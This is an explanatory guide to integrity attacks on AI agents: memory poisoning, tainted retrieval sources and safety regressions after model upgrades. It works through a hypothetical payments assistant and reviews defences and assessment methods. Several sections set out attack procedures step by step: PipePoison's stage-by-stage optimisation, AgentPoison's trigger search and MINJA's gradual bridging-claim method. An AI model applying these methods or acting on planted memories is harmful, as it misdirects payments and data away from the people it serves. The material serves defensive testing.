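# Integrity attacks on AI agents: poisoned memory, tainted retrieval sources and regressions after a model upgrade

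## What the lethal trifecta covers and what it leaves out

An AI agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop. The model reads a request, picks an action, sees the result and picks the next action. It acts through tools, which are functions provided by the surrounding software, such as searching a mailbox, writing a file or preparing a bank transfer. At each step, the model can take into account only what is in its context window, which is the text the software passes to it, including the operator's standing instructions, the user's request and the results of earlier tool calls.

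A session is a stretch of work with one context window. When the session ends, the agent loses the text in that window and starts the next session with a fresh one. Two common additions give the agent access to older or outside material. Persistent memory is information an agent saves in one session and reads in later ones. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means searching a document collection and giving the best matches to the model before it answers.

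Much of the text an agent reads comes from people its owner has never met. Language models follow instructions that they find in text, and they have no reliable way to tell whose instructions they are reading. Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, puts this down to how the software works: it joins the user's words and a stranger's web page into one sequence before the model sees either. A prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model follows as if it were an instruction from its user or operator. Willison, a software developer, coined the term after SQL injection, an older attack in which words typed into a web form end up running as a database command. (Jailbreaking, where users talk a model out of its own rules, is a separate problem, and he complains that developers who confuse the two tend to ignore both.)

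*CIA Triad*, a glossary entry from the Open Source Security Foundation, lists three security requirements for any system: confidentiality (only authorised people can see or disclose information), integrity (nobody improperly alters or destroys it) and availability (people can reach it reliably and on time). Exfiltration (sending private data out of a system to an attacker) breaks confidentiality. An integrity attack makes an agent believe, say or do something wrong, whether or not any data leaks.

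### A rule about theft

Willison published his rule in June 2025. An agent has the "lethal trifecta" when it combines

- access to private data,
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any route by which an attacker's text or images can reach the model, and
- a way to communicate externally.

Theft by prompt injection needs all three conditions. Without the attacker's text, the agent receives no hostile instructions, and without private data, there is nothing worth stealing. Without an outbound channel, the agent may still obey and collect the whole inbox, but it can't send the contents anywhere. A designer can therefore block the theft by removing any one condition, without having to recognise the attack. Recognition is unreliable. Vendors sell filters that supposedly catch 95% of injections, which Willison calls a failing grade in security, since an attacker can keep rewording an injection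 until it gets through.

Willison's list of products that researchers had already exploited this way runs from ChatGPT in April 2023 to Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. In almost every case, the vendor fixed the problem by blocking the route through which data could be sent out. A few months later, in *How to stop AI's "lethal trifecta"*, he argued that removing one of the three elements is the only reliable prevention, and that the ability to send data out is generally the easiest to remove.

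OpenAI has since turned that advice into a ChatGPT setting. According to OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, the setting restricts browsing to cached pages, switches off agent mode and blocks other outbound requests. It does not change how memory works, and OpenAI warns on the same page that an instruction hidden in an uploaded file can still change ChatGPT's behaviour and produce a wrong answer.

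Willison offered the trifecta as a rule about data theft, so none of this counts against it. He opened by warning that the combination "can let an attacker steal your data". In November 2025, he wrote in *New prompt injection papers* that the trifecta "only covers the risk of data exfiltration" and that injection brings other, nastier risks. Passing it therefore doesn't show that an agent is safe from other attacks. Blue41, which sells agent monitoring and so has an interest in the point, gives the example of an insurer's claims agent that reads a hidden instruction in a claim and pays out €4,800, though no data is stolen.

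### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

On 31 October 2025 Meta published a rule with a wider reach. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) names three properties:

- [A] the agent can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

Meta argues that until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties within a session. If a task needs all three and the agent can't start a new session, which Meta explains as a fresh context window, the agent shouldn't run on its own. A person or some other reliable check has to approve what it does.

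Meta gives the example of an email assistant that receives a spam message meant to make it steal data. The designer can let the assistant read only mail from trusted senders (dropping A), keep it away from real data and systems (dropping B), or let it send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft (restricting C). An agent may also change configuration during a session. For example, it could browse the web without sensitive access, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

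The important addition is "change state", which covers actions such as deleting a file, editing a supplier record or paying an invoice, none of which has to reveal a secret. Willison welcomed the addition for this reason, but he later objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrusted input and state change as "safe", although it can do harm without any access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] includes every sensitive system, so an agent without [B] can write only to things that don't matter, such as a sandbox. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

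Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but it depends heavily on deciding which systems matter. Meta also sets aside results of injection that it considers less consequential, such as misinformation in the agent's response. That is reasonable for a chatbot, but less so when someone in a finance department acts on the response.

### An accounts-payable assistant

Suppose a company gives its finance team an assistant for paying suppliers. The assistant reads the emails that suppliers send to a shared mailbox. It searches a library of company policies by RAG, keeps supplier details such as bank accounts in persistent memory, and drafts payments for a clerk to release. It can't send email, open web pages or transmit anything outside the company. (A released payment does carry a short reference to whoever receives it, so assume that the payment system fills in that field without the assistant's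 help.)

This assistant passes the trifecta test because it can't communicate externally. It has private data and reads untrusted content, but an attacker can't use it to steal the supplier list. Under the stricter Rule of Two, an assistant that did all its work in one session would have all three properties and would need the clerk's approval for each payment. The clerk may still not notice a wrong account number, because the draft shows a familiar supplier and the right amount, and nobody knows the account number by heart.

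A false memory could send a payment to the wrong account. An attacker emails the shared mailbox, posing as a real supplier, and announces a change of bank. The assistant saves the new account number. Three weeks later a genuine invoice arrives, the clerk asks for a payment, and the assistant drafts it to the saved account. The email needn't contain anything that looks like an instruction to an AI. It can read just like the notices honest suppliers send when they change banks.

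A planted policy document changes the rules an assistant follows rather than the facts it uses. Suppose the company requires a phone call to the supplier before anyone pays into a new account. A contractor with upload rights to the policy library adds a page that waives the call for small invoices, worded so that a search about changed bank details ranks it near the top. The assistant looks up the rule, finds the waiver and drafts the payment without warning the clerk. The attack may need only a few documents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cites an earlier experiment, PoisonedRAG, in which a few crafted texts in a collection reliably steered a model's answers towards the attacker's choice.

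A new model could cause the same wrong payment even if the memory and the library stay the same. Suppose the company tests the assistant on its old model, and the assistant declines to use an account number that arrived only by email and asks the clerk. The company then switches to a newer model that does most of the job better. Given the same email and notes, the new model drafts the payment without asking.

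### The gap between sessions

For an agent without memory, as *Utility Under Attack* (2026) observes, whatever an attacker achieves ends with the request, because the software throws the context window away. Persistent memory removes that limit, and it does so in a way that slips between the two halves of the Rule of Two. Imagine that the finance team reads Meta's post and splits the work to comply:

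| Session | [A] Untrusted input | [B] Sensitive systems or data | [C] Change state or communicate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monday: read supplier emails, save notes | Yes | No access | Saves notes to memory |
| Thursday: draft payments | No emails in view | Yes | Drafts payments |

Neither session has all three properties. On Monday the assistant reads the attacker's email and saves a note, but it has no access to a payment system. On Thursday it starts with a fresh context window, reads its own note and drafts the payment without reading any new untrusted text. Meta's rule offers starting a new session as the way to avoid the problem, but this only removes the email from the context window, and the note it led the assistant to save stays in memory.

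mbgsec's blog post *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) raised part of this problem within a day of Meta's post. It asks whether "change state" includes the agent's own internal state, guesses that it doesn't, and adds that including it would be crucial for agents with a persistent scratch pad. But even if the note counted as a state change, Monday's session would have only [A] and [C], so the rule would still allow it. The error happens on Thursday, when the assistant treats its note as trusted. *Authorization Architectures* describes the later session as inheriting an authority decision that no human made.

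Two experiments from November 2026 show this happening. *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) exposed agents to hostile rules, removed the hostile content, and then gave the agents a legitimate task in a new session. In one case, an imported note makes the agent name Harbor Clearing as the recipient in expense summaries. After someone deletes the note, the agent writes a complete summary that names Harbor Clearing instead of the rightful recipient, Northstar Travel. Across four pairings of agent software and model, agents that had kept an injected rule from outside content followed it in 59% to 76% of later tasks. In more than half of the later tasks, the agent made the attacker's choice, finished the job and showed no odd behaviour. The set-up favours the attacker because the first task explicitly asks the agent to adopt a workflow convention. The percentages also leave out cases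 where the agent never kept the rule.

In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, Motwani (2026) built a simulated back-office agent very similar to the accounts-payable assistant. The agent works through 60 sessions for twenty invented companies, with false payout accounts and other items planted in the documents it reads. A request that depends on a planted item comes 1 to 40 sessions later. With no defence, planted items led to a wrong action in 2% of cases for Claude Haiku 5.5, 93% for Llama 4 Maverick, and between 23% and 43% for the other four models. Motwani used fixed, simple wording and did not try to get around any safeguards, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more often.

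The breakdown by type of planted item matters more than the range. Claude Sonnet 5.5 never carried out a planted standing instruction, but it took a wrong action 86% of the time when the item was a false detail that filled a gap in what the user had provided. Developers have worked hard to make models ignore injected instructions, apparently with success. Willison (2026), in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, reports a test commissioned by Anthropic in which all 720 injection attempts on its coding agent failed, though he wants more independent confirmation. But a model that is very good at refusing injected instructions can still accept a false account number for a supplier from a forged email, because the number isn't an instruction.

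The gap also weakens the trifecta as a check for data theft, the threat it was meant to cover. *Trojan Hippo* (Piet, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which a single crafted email leaves a dormant entry in an agent's memory. The entry becomes active only when the user later brings up a subject such as money or health, and the agent then sends out the private details. Anyone who checked only that later session would find private data and an outbound channel but no untrusted content.

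### Carrying the taint forward

Both rules have a good defense in taint tracking, a long-used security technique in which software marks data from an untrusted source and anything derived from it. If Monday's email is tainted, so is the note that the assistant makes from it, and so is Thursday's session once the assistant reads the note. That session then has [A], [B] and [C], so it needs supervision under the Rule of Two. The trifecta can be extended in the same way, so that "exposure to untrusted content" includes content that arrived weeks ago and is now stored in memory as the agent's own notes.

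The reply is right and repairs the logic of both rules, but it requires a label that outlives the session, which ordinary agent software doesn't provide. In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai, Wen and Tang (2026) give the example of an agent that stores a note from a document on day 1 and writes it into a report on day 4. A tracker that keeps labels only while a session runs can't connect the report to the document. Their system recovers the link by saving the labels with the memory and restoring them later. As built, it audits logs after the event, so it would explain the wrong payment but wouldn't stop it.

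Ouyang and Hou (2026) point out in *MemLineage* that when an agent summarises an outside document and saves the summary, the agent is the author of the new entry. A check on who wrote it will therefore pass, even if the document was untrusted. To track the taint, the software has to record what each entry came from as well as who wrote it, and block sensitive actions that rely on anything derived from an untrusted source.

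Even a perfect label leaves the company with a decision to make, because honest suppliers change banks too and their emails get the same mark as the forgery. But with the label, the software can replace "Release this payment?", which is hard to answer well, with "This account number came from an email on 3 March and nobody has confirmed it", which gives the clerk a reason to call and check. In the policy library, the mark's accuracy depends on how well the company knows who can upload. If the software counts every internal document as trusted, it won't mark the contractor's waiver as tainted.

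### Why a model upgrade belongs here

The company or its provider usually upgrades a model for good reasons, and the upgrade need not involve anyone hostile. It belongs with poisoned memory and tainted retrieval sources because it can remove resistance to attacks that earlier tests had shown, and an attacker can exploit that loss without having caused it.

Newer models aren't reliably harder to fool. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that attacks succeeded 5.76% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8, 2.72% against its successor Fable 5, and 8.19% against the next point release. Whether an upgrade helps can also depend on the test. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of injections hidden in what an agent reads, the share of attacks that compromised the agent fell from 26.3% for GPT-5 to 12.6% for GPT-5.4. *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call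 of Cthulhu TRPG* (2026) had models run a role-playing game and measured how often a player's wording persuaded them to skip a compulsory dice roll. A game is very different from a finance department, but this failure is similar to an assistant being persuaded to skip a compulsory phone call. The rate rose from 14.34% for GPT-5 to 18.17% for GPT-5.4.

Motwani's results suggest how this could go wrong for the accounts-payable assistant. In one condition, the software labelled untrusted memories and left each model to decide what to do about them. Planted items then succeeded in 1% of cases with GPT-6 Luna and 15% with GPT-6.1 Terra. Without labels, they succeeded in 41% of cases with Luna and 28% with Terra. A company that relied on labels but compared the models without them would have picked Terra, the more vulnerable of the two when labels are used. The figures don't measure an upgrade,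 because Terra is a different model and not Luna's replacement. But Motwani warns that an update can change whether a model respects labels, and argues for this reason that the software should enforce the rule itself.

Stored memory adds to the risk of a model upgrade because an attack planted before the upgrade can succeed after it. Suppose the old model saved forged bank account details in its notes but declined to use them without asking. The details are still there when the new model takes over, and it might use them without asking, even if the attacker does nothing more.

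## Deciding what to test: stores, writers, readers and harms

An assessment should begin with a list of what the agent reads and who can change it. Without that list, an assessor tends to test the obvious route, such as a hostile email, and miss the note that the email causes the agent to save.

### The inventory

1. List every store the agent reads. A store is anything that holds text from before the current request, such as saved memories, document collections, mailboxes, earlier messages in a conversation, configuration files and standing instructions.
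2. For each store, list everyone and everything that can write to it. Include other software and the agent itself. Where the agent writes the entries, also list whoever supplies the text it works from.
3. For each store, list the later tasks that read it and what those tasks can do.
4. List everyone who can change the model.

Assessors who search for stores usually find more than the feature labelled "memory". OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (OWASP is a non-profit foundation known for its lists of common security risks) describes an attack that Cisco's researchers found on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A developer copies a software project, the agent suggests installing missing packages, and the developer approves. Hostile code then reaches the agent's memory and its global hooks configuration, which controls scripts that run automatically as the agent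 works. The effects carried over to other projects and survived a reboot. Anthropic later stopped placing user memories in the agent's standing instructions, which closed the route Cisco had reported. An assessor who had listed only the memory file would have missed the hooks. MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, also lists earlier messages in a thread among the things an attacker can poison.

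Database permissions can be misleading about who writes to a store. The permissions for the accounts-payable assistant's supplier notes might list only the assistant and omit everyone who can email the shared mailbox.

The list of people who can change the model should include the provider if the software requests the model by an alias, a name that the provider can point at a newer model. The model may then change on a day that nobody at the company chose. A pinned version, by contrast, is a fixed release requested by its exact name.

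### Three levels of attacker access

What a test measures depends heavily on the access it gives the attacker.

- **Direct write:** the attacker can add or change entries in the store itself, like the contractor with upload rights to the policy library.
- **Ordinary user:** the attacker can only talk to the agent and has to get something saved through normal use.
- **Content only:** the attacker can't use the agent or open its stores, but can publish or send something the agent may read.

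Published success rates measure different stages of an attack, so they aren't directly comparable. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) gives figures for several well-known attacks. PoisonedRAG corrupted more than 90% of the answers it targeted, with as few as five planted documents in a collection of over 10,000. AgentPoison, which plants entries that respond to a chosen trigger, succeeded more than 80% of the time with less than 0.1% of the store poisoned. MINJA, which uses only ordinary queries, had 98.2% "injection success". The PoisonedRAG and AgentPoison figures were measured with the attacker's text already in the store. MINJA's figure measures how often the text was saved, so it doesn't show how often the agent later did any harm.

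A content-only attack on memory succeeds only if the agent reads the content, saves it, fetches it for a later task and acts on it. The overall success rate is the product of the rates at these four steps, where each rate counts only the attempts that reached that step. Suppose a false note leads to a wrong payment 90% of the time once it is in memory, but the agent reads and saves only one in twenty hostile emails. The attack then works 4.5% of the time. A direct-write test would measure 90% because it skips the reading and saving.

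The direct-write figure is a ceiling only if the tester used the best possible attack, since someone who can write anything to a store can write whatever a weaker attacker could have got saved. A later session may trust a note that the agent wrote itself more than the text the tester pasted in, so a good direct-write result doesn't show that the email route is safe. Defences don't carry over between levels either. Tighter permissions on the policy library would stop the contractor but not a forged supplier email.

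Results for ordinary users depend on whether users share a memory. If everyone has their own, a malicious user mostly poisons their own agent.

An assessor reading someone else's study should check how the text got into the store rather than rely on the study's label for the attacker. Chu, for example, attributes the poisoning of document collections to an "external" attacker, meaning someone with no access to the system, but also gives that attacker write access to the collection.

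### What counts as harm, and for how long

The assessor should define harm before testing, because the same result can pass or fail depending on the definition. Suppose the assistant drafts a payment to a forged account but adds a remark that the account number is new. The attack has succeeded if harm means a drafted payment, but it may not have if harm means a released one, because the clerk might read the remark and call the supplier.

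For the accounts-payable assistant, the definition should cover at least these outcomes:

- a wrong answer, such as telling the clerk that a new account needs no phone call;
- a wrong action, such as drafting a payment to the attacker's account;
- a slanted recommendation, such as repeatedly putting one supplier's invoices at the top of the queue;
- refusal of valid work, such as declining to pay an honest supplier because a false note says it is under investigation.

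A slanted recommendation rarely shows up in a single run. Chu imagines a financial adviser whose model has a hidden preference for certain securities. No single recommendation is badly wrong, but the harm builds up over thousands of them. To detect this, the assessor has to make the same requests with clean stores and compare how often each recommendation appears. Refusals need the same comparison, because a cautious agent refuses some valid requests even when it isn't under attack. Refusals are also easy to overlook. Chu's summary of attacks on memory lists integrity and confidentiality as the attackers' goals but leaves out availability, which wrongful refusals reduce.

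The assessor should also decide how long to keep looking after the write, based on how often later tasks read the store. If some suppliers invoice quarterly, a test that covers one month of work may never reach the payment. Chu gives an invented example in which a help-desk agent saves a hidden instruction from a PDF and approves a fraudulent refund six weeks later. A tester needn't wait three months, since software can run the sessions in between quickly, but the test clock must also move forward if the agent deletes or summarises memories by date. Setting the period in advance also keeps testers from stopping early because of a run of clean results.

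Here is the completed inventory for the accounts-payable assistant. The table includes the last row, although it isn't a store, because a change there affects how the assistant uses everything above it.

| Store or setting | Who can write to it or change it | Later tasks that read it | Main harm to test for | Keep looking until |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supplier notes in memory | The assistant, using emails (content only) or clerks' requests (ordinary user); database administrators (direct write) | Every payment draft | Payment to the wrong account; refusal to pay an honest supplier | The least frequent supplier has sent another invoice |
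| Policy library | Policy staff and the contractor (direct write) | Every rule lookup | Clerk told to skip the phone call | Several suppliers have changed banks |
| Shared mailbox | Anyone with the address (content only) | Reading invoices; updating notes | False details saved; invoices put in the wrong order | The assistant no longer searches the email or uses notes made from it |
| Standing instructions | IT staff (direct write) | Every task | Any of the four harms | Every type of task has run |
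| Model | IT staff; the provider, if the software uses an alias | Every task | The assistant stops asking about unconfirmed accounts | Every test has run again after the change |

It would be reasonable to start with the supplier notes, because strangers can influence them by email and every payment depends on them.

### Where the research is thin

The assessor can check the inventory against published lists of threats. Chu's April 2026 survey sorts 116 papers by the layer of the agent they concern and by the delay between planting an attack and its harmful effect. The seven layers are the underlying model, the agent's reasoning, memory, tools, coordination with other agents, outside components such as software packages, and governance. The harm may occur immediately, later in the same session, or in a later session. A fourth timing class, not bounded by sessions, covers slow drift and attacks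 trained into the model itself.

Some papers fit more than one combination, so the survey makes 144 assignments. Immediate attacks account for 63, attacks within a session for 42 and attacks that cross into a later session for 21. Memory has 25 assignments, six of them about later sessions, the category that includes the false supplier note. Slow attacks (those in a later session or with no session limit) on coordination, outside components and governance are the least covered area, with nine assignments, or 6.3%. Chu also found no published defence for seven of the 28 combinations of layer and timing.

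None of the benchmarks in the survey tested attacks in later sessions or attacks with no session limit. MemHarmBench and Motwani's simulation, both from November 2026, have since tested attacks in later sessions.

The counts are approximate, because Chu did all the sorting alone and claims no accuracy finer than plus or minus one paper per cell. They also measure how much research each area has received, not how dangerous it is. Chu argues that the least-studied area contains the most severe threats and gives long-term memory corruption as an example, although the survey puts memory in a different, better-studied layer.

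A model upgrade does not fit naturally into this scheme because the timing classes cover only attacks and gradual drift. An assessor who worked only from the survey's grid could fill in every cell without testing the new model.

### What OWASP lists as ASI06

OWASP (2025) published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025, after working with more than 100 experts. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, present the list as a response to real incidents. They cite an attack on the memory of Google's Gemini for the sixth entry, "Memory & Context Poisoning" (ASI06).

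According to *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by the list's co-lead, ASI06 covers attacks that put false or misleading content into an agent's current context or into something it keeps, such as summaries, RAG entries or saved outputs. The agent later treats that content as true. In the Gemini example, the planted text leads to wrong answers weeks later. ASI06 therefore covers both poisoned memory and poisoned document collections. A report may also file poisoned document collections under "vector and embedding weaknesses", an entry in OWASP's separate 2026 list for language-model applications (SC Media, *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*). That entry concerns the numerical indexes that many retrieval systems search.

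An early public draft of the entry, *ASI06*, by Beck, Habler and Mohsin, is more useful for building an inventory. It describes three ways to attack a document collection: planting false information in a source that the system collects from, such as a wiki or an email; gaining access to the database and uploading files directly; and uploading a hostile document as an ordinary user. These match the content-only, direct-write and ordinary-user levels, respectively. The draft also includes "cognitive drift", in which an agent's memory becomes wrong without an attacker, for example because the agent summarised a conversation badly or someone only partly undid an earlier poisoning. The risk of bad summaries is a good reason to list the agent's own summariser as a writer.

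The example closest to the accounts-payable assistant appears under a different entry, ASI09, which concerns people trusting agents too much. Sotiropoulos describes an assistant that declares a supplier payment safe because of a poisoned memory, and a finance worker who approves it. A test limited to ASI06 might stop once the assistant gives the false assurance, without checking whether the worker would catch it.

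None of the ten entries covers a legitimate new model that handles old cases worse. The supply-chain entry, ASI04, covers only poisoned or impersonated models.

### The AI Risk Quadrant

Adversa AI, a security vendor, published the AI Risk Quadrant in June 2026 and used it to score 100 agents. It has a commercial interest in companies worrying about agent security, but it also publishes its formula and weights, so anyone can check what the score responds to:

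Score = B × (A × D / 7 + 5) / (A + 5)

A is the attack surface, from 1 to 10, and measures how easily an attacker can compromise the agent. B is the blast radius, also from 1 to 10, and measures how much damage a compromised agent could do. D is the strength of the agent's defences, from 0 to 15. If an agent has the full lethal trifecta, A is at least 4.8. When D is 7, the score equals B. A larger attack surface lowers the score when D is below 7 and raises it when D is above 7.

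A higher score is meant to be better, even though the score rises with the damage an agent could do. Adversa AI says it measures how much capability a company can adopt when the defences match the exposure. An AI pipeline works out the ratings from public documents, without attacking the agents, and people review flagged results and approve the final list.

Persistent memory makes up 10% of A, so going from no memory to the worst possible rating adds one point to A. For an agent with A and B both at 5, that extra point lowers the score from 4.29 to 4.22 if D is 5, but raises it from 5.71 to 5.78 if D is 9. The increase would make sense if the defences protected the memory, but D has no separate rating for that, and an agent can earn its D points through sandboxing, approval rules and logging.

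Retrieval poisoning falls mainly under "external data", which makes up 14% of A and also covers websites, emails, files and plug-in marketplaces. The ratings describe a product's default configuration, so they can't show whether a particular company lets a contractor upload policies.

The formula works especially badly for the accounts-payable assistant. B depends on running code, file access, network access, credentials, acting without approval and control of infrastructure. The assistant gets one point for read-only access to the policy library and two for actions that need a clerk's approval, so its B is about 1.1, which the method labels "low risk". But its overall score stays below 2 even with the highest possible A and D, and the method labels any overall score below 3 "critical risk". Neither label has much to do with whether the assistant would send a payment to a thief, because B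 has no factor for a wrong answer that a person acts on.

The quadrant has no factor for a change of model either. If a new model starts using unconfirmed account numbers, the published score stays the same unless public evidence of the problem changes the ratings in a later edition.

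## How an agent's memory gets poisoned

Researchers call the three stages of a memory attack write, retrieve and use, and the attack can fail at any of them. The accounts-payable assistant might leave the forged bank details out of its notes. It might save them in words that don't match its search when it handles the next invoice. Or it might find them and still use the account number on the supplier's contract.

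### Write, retrieve and use as scores

Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, score each stage and use the scores to guide PipePoison, an attack that improves a hostile text by repeatedly running it on agents the attacker has set up locally. Let x be the text the attacker plants, g the attacker's goal, and q a later request on the attacker's chosen subject.

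W(x) scores what the agent writes to memory after reading x. PipePoison compares the memory before and after, and gives each new or altered entry two marks between 0 and 1, one for how close its meaning is to g and one for how many key terms it keeps from the goal and the expected requests. An entry's score is the square root of the product of its two marks, and W(x) is the highest score. If the agent saves nothing, W(x) is 0.

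R(x, q) is 1 if that highest-scoring entry is among the K entries the agent fetches for q, and 0 otherwise.

U(x, q) scores the use. PipePoison runs the request twice, once with the entry in memory and once without it, and measures how closely the agent's behaviour matches g each time:

U = match with the entry / (match with the entry + match without it)

An entry that makes no difference usually scores 0.5 here, because both runs match g equally well.

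PipePoison then works out how much of the attack is lost at each stage:

- writing loss = 1 − W
- retrieval loss = W × (1 − R)
- use loss = W × R × (1 − U)

These add up to 1 − WRU, the shortfall of the whole attack. PipePoison revises its guidance for the stage with the largest loss, generates a new text and tries again. Defenders can use the same calculation to see which stage is stopping an attack. If an agent is safe only because its search rarely finds the poisoned entry, a better search may make it unsafe.

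Zang and colleagues use the scores only to steer the attack, and report results as success rates. Write success means the saved entry preserves the attacker's goal. Retrieval success means an entry derived from x is among the top K, even if its harmful part is gone. The attack utilization rate (AUR) is the share of attempts in which the agent's actions or final answer meet the attacker's goal after all three stages. Multiplying the write and retrieval rates gives no meaningful figure, because a harmless remnant can count as a retrieval.

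### What a memory writer does to the attacker's text

Many agents have a memory writer, usually a language model with its own instructions, that picks out what seems worth keeping from what the agent reads and summarises or rewords it rather than saving it word for word. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for poisoning through memory, treats the write as an operation on the old memory and the record of the whole session that may extract facts, link entries or merge them. That record includes the attacker's text alongside the user's own words.

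Rewriting can block an attack if the summary leaves out the harmful detail, or keeps it but loses the words that a later search would have matched. Rewriting can also help the attacker. If the assistant reduces a forged email to a supplier's name and a new account number, the note omits the odd sender address and looks like any other.

Zang and colleagues measured this blocking by running four earlier attacks on four open-source memory systems. When they put the attacker's original text straight into the store, later requests fetched it 93.1% of the time. That fell to 77.9% when a memory writer processed the text first. An attacker can't make up the difference just by adding search terms, because editing the texts to make them easier to find lowered write success from 59.4% to 47.3%.

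PipePoison, which works on all three stages together, did much better. Zang and colleagues ran it on GPT-5.4 with 12 combinations of agent framework and memory system, and filled each store with 1,000 genuine memories, including the correct answers. Write success averaged 76.1% and AUR 73.4%, against 54.3% AUR for the best earlier attack. Without any poisoning, the agents did what the attacker wanted 0.35% of the time. Dividing AUR by write success suggests that the agents acted on about 96% of the entries that still carried the attacker's goal, so most of the resistance came from the memory writer and very little from the agent's judgement once the entry was in place.

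These figures assume that the agent reads the planted text and that the attacker has practised on the same configuration as the victim's. When the framework or memory system and the models were all new to the attack, AUR was 58% to 64%. The attack was also weaker in tests where a tool returned ten items instead of one. Write success fell from 75–83% to 52–61%, because there was more material that the agent could store instead of the hostile text.

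### AgentPoison: direct access and a trigger

The older attacks differ mainly in how much access the attacker needs. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) assumes the most, an attacker who can add a few entries to the store, perhaps because a third party hosts it or it draws on pages that anyone can edit. Each planted entry pairs a harmful action with an ordinary request that contains a trigger, a short string of words. The agent behaves normally until someone's request contains the trigger. It then fetches the planted entries as examples of how to respond and copies them.

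To make sure the agent fetches those entries, the attack exploits the way many agents search. The software turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and fetches the entries nearest to the request. Chen and colleagues look for a trigger that moves any request containing it into an otherwise empty region, where the planted entries are its only neighbours. They minimise

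L_uni + λ L_cpt, subject to L_tar ≤ η_tar and L_coh ≤ η_coh

L_uni falls as requests with the trigger move away from the genuine entries, and L_cpt falls as they bunch together. λ sets the balance between the two. The limit on L_tar keeps the model likely to choose the harmful action, and the limit on L_coh keeps the trigger readable, so a filter for odd-looking text is less likely to catch it. The search replaces one piece of the trigger at a time and keeps the best candidates. It needs full access to an embedding model, but triggers tuned on one model often worked on others.

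The tests covered a driving agent, a question-answering agent and a health-records agent, running on GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 models that are now several generations old. On average, the agents retrieved only planted entries in 81.2% of tests, and the attack achieved its final effect, such as a collision, in 62.6%. Only the retrieval figure supports the success rate of over 80% in the abstract and in Chu's survey. For the health-records agent, Chen and colleagues added two entries to about 700 genuine ones, so nearly 0.3% of the store was poisoned, compared with the abstract's figure of less than 0.1%.

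Even 62.6% may overstate the attack's success. In one set-up with Llama 3, the health-records agent chose the attacker's action in 21.5% of the tests where it had fetched the planted entries, yet the final effect occurred in 65.6% of all tests. Some of those effects may have been the agent's ordinary mistakes, since it got only 37.7% of requests right when nobody was attacking it.

The attacker also needs a way to get the trigger into someone else's request. With the accounts-payable assistant, that might be an invoice reference that the clerk pastes in.

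### MINJA: poisoning through ordinary requests

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack by an ordinary user who sends requests and reads the answers. It needs no direct access to the agent's memory and no trigger. The targeted agents save each request with their reasoning and later fetch similar records as examples, so the attacker has to get the agent to write the bad reasoning itself.

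Suppose the attacker wants questions about patient A to bring up the records of patient B.

1. The attacker asks an ordinary question about A and adds a claim that A's data is now stored under B.
2. The agent accepts the claim. Its reasoning opens with a "bridging step", a statement that links A to B, and continues with a search for B's data. The software saves the question and the reasoning.
3. The attacker asks again with part of the claim removed, and keeps shortening it. The agent now fetches its own earlier records and copies the bridging step from them, so it needs less and less prompting.
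4. Eventually the saved record contains a normal question about A, with no claim attached, followed by reasoning about B. When a real user asks about A, the agent finds this record and copies it.

The shortening matters because the agent fetches records by their similarity to the victim's question, and a strange claim attached to a recorded question would make it less similar.

Dong and colleagues tested the attack on health-records, shopping and multiple-choice agents built on GPT-4 and GPT-4o. On average, 98.2% of the attacker's requests produced the reasoning they were meant to plant, and 76.8% of the victims' later requests reproduced it. The rate for victims' requests ranged from 57.0% for swapping patients to 98.9% for steering shoppers to a different product. The attack required all users to share one memory. Dong and colleagues argue that shared memory is common and that an attacker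 could otherwise take over a victim's account, but taking over an account is much harder than typing questions.

Genuine records in the memory store can weaken the attack. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of ordinary requests mixed in with the attack from 25 to 100, the success rate for swapping patients fell from 68.9% to 31.1%. The rate for swapping medications fell only from 95.6% to 88.9%, and the rate for the shopping attack hardly changed. They suggest that questions about patients are short and very similar, so genuine records crowd out the planted ones.

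The drop was much steeper when Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated the patient swap in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*. With an empty memory, the attack worked 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 52.94% on Llama 3.1 8B. With six genuine memories already stored, two of them about the victim, the rates fell to 6.67% and 0%. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because Sunil and colleagues used a single pair of patients and only two attack requests before each test. Their agent also searched its memory by counting the characters that differ between two texts, which favours genuine questions that name the same patient in nearly the same words.

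A larger store didn't stop a version of MINJA on a newer model. Zang and colleagues adapted the attack's wording for planted web content and tested it on GPT-5.4, with 1,000 genuine memories in each store. The attack reached 48.2% AUR. Genuine memories seem to protect an agent when they resemble the victim's request more closely than the planted ones do, and this seems to matter more than how many there are. A test on an empty store will probably overstate the risk to an agent that has been in use for a year, but the assessor can't know by how much without filling the store with realistic entries.

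MINJA's repeated questions might also attract attention. *InjecMEM* (2026) describes an attack that needs only one interaction and no access to the store.

### MemoryGraft: false records of past success

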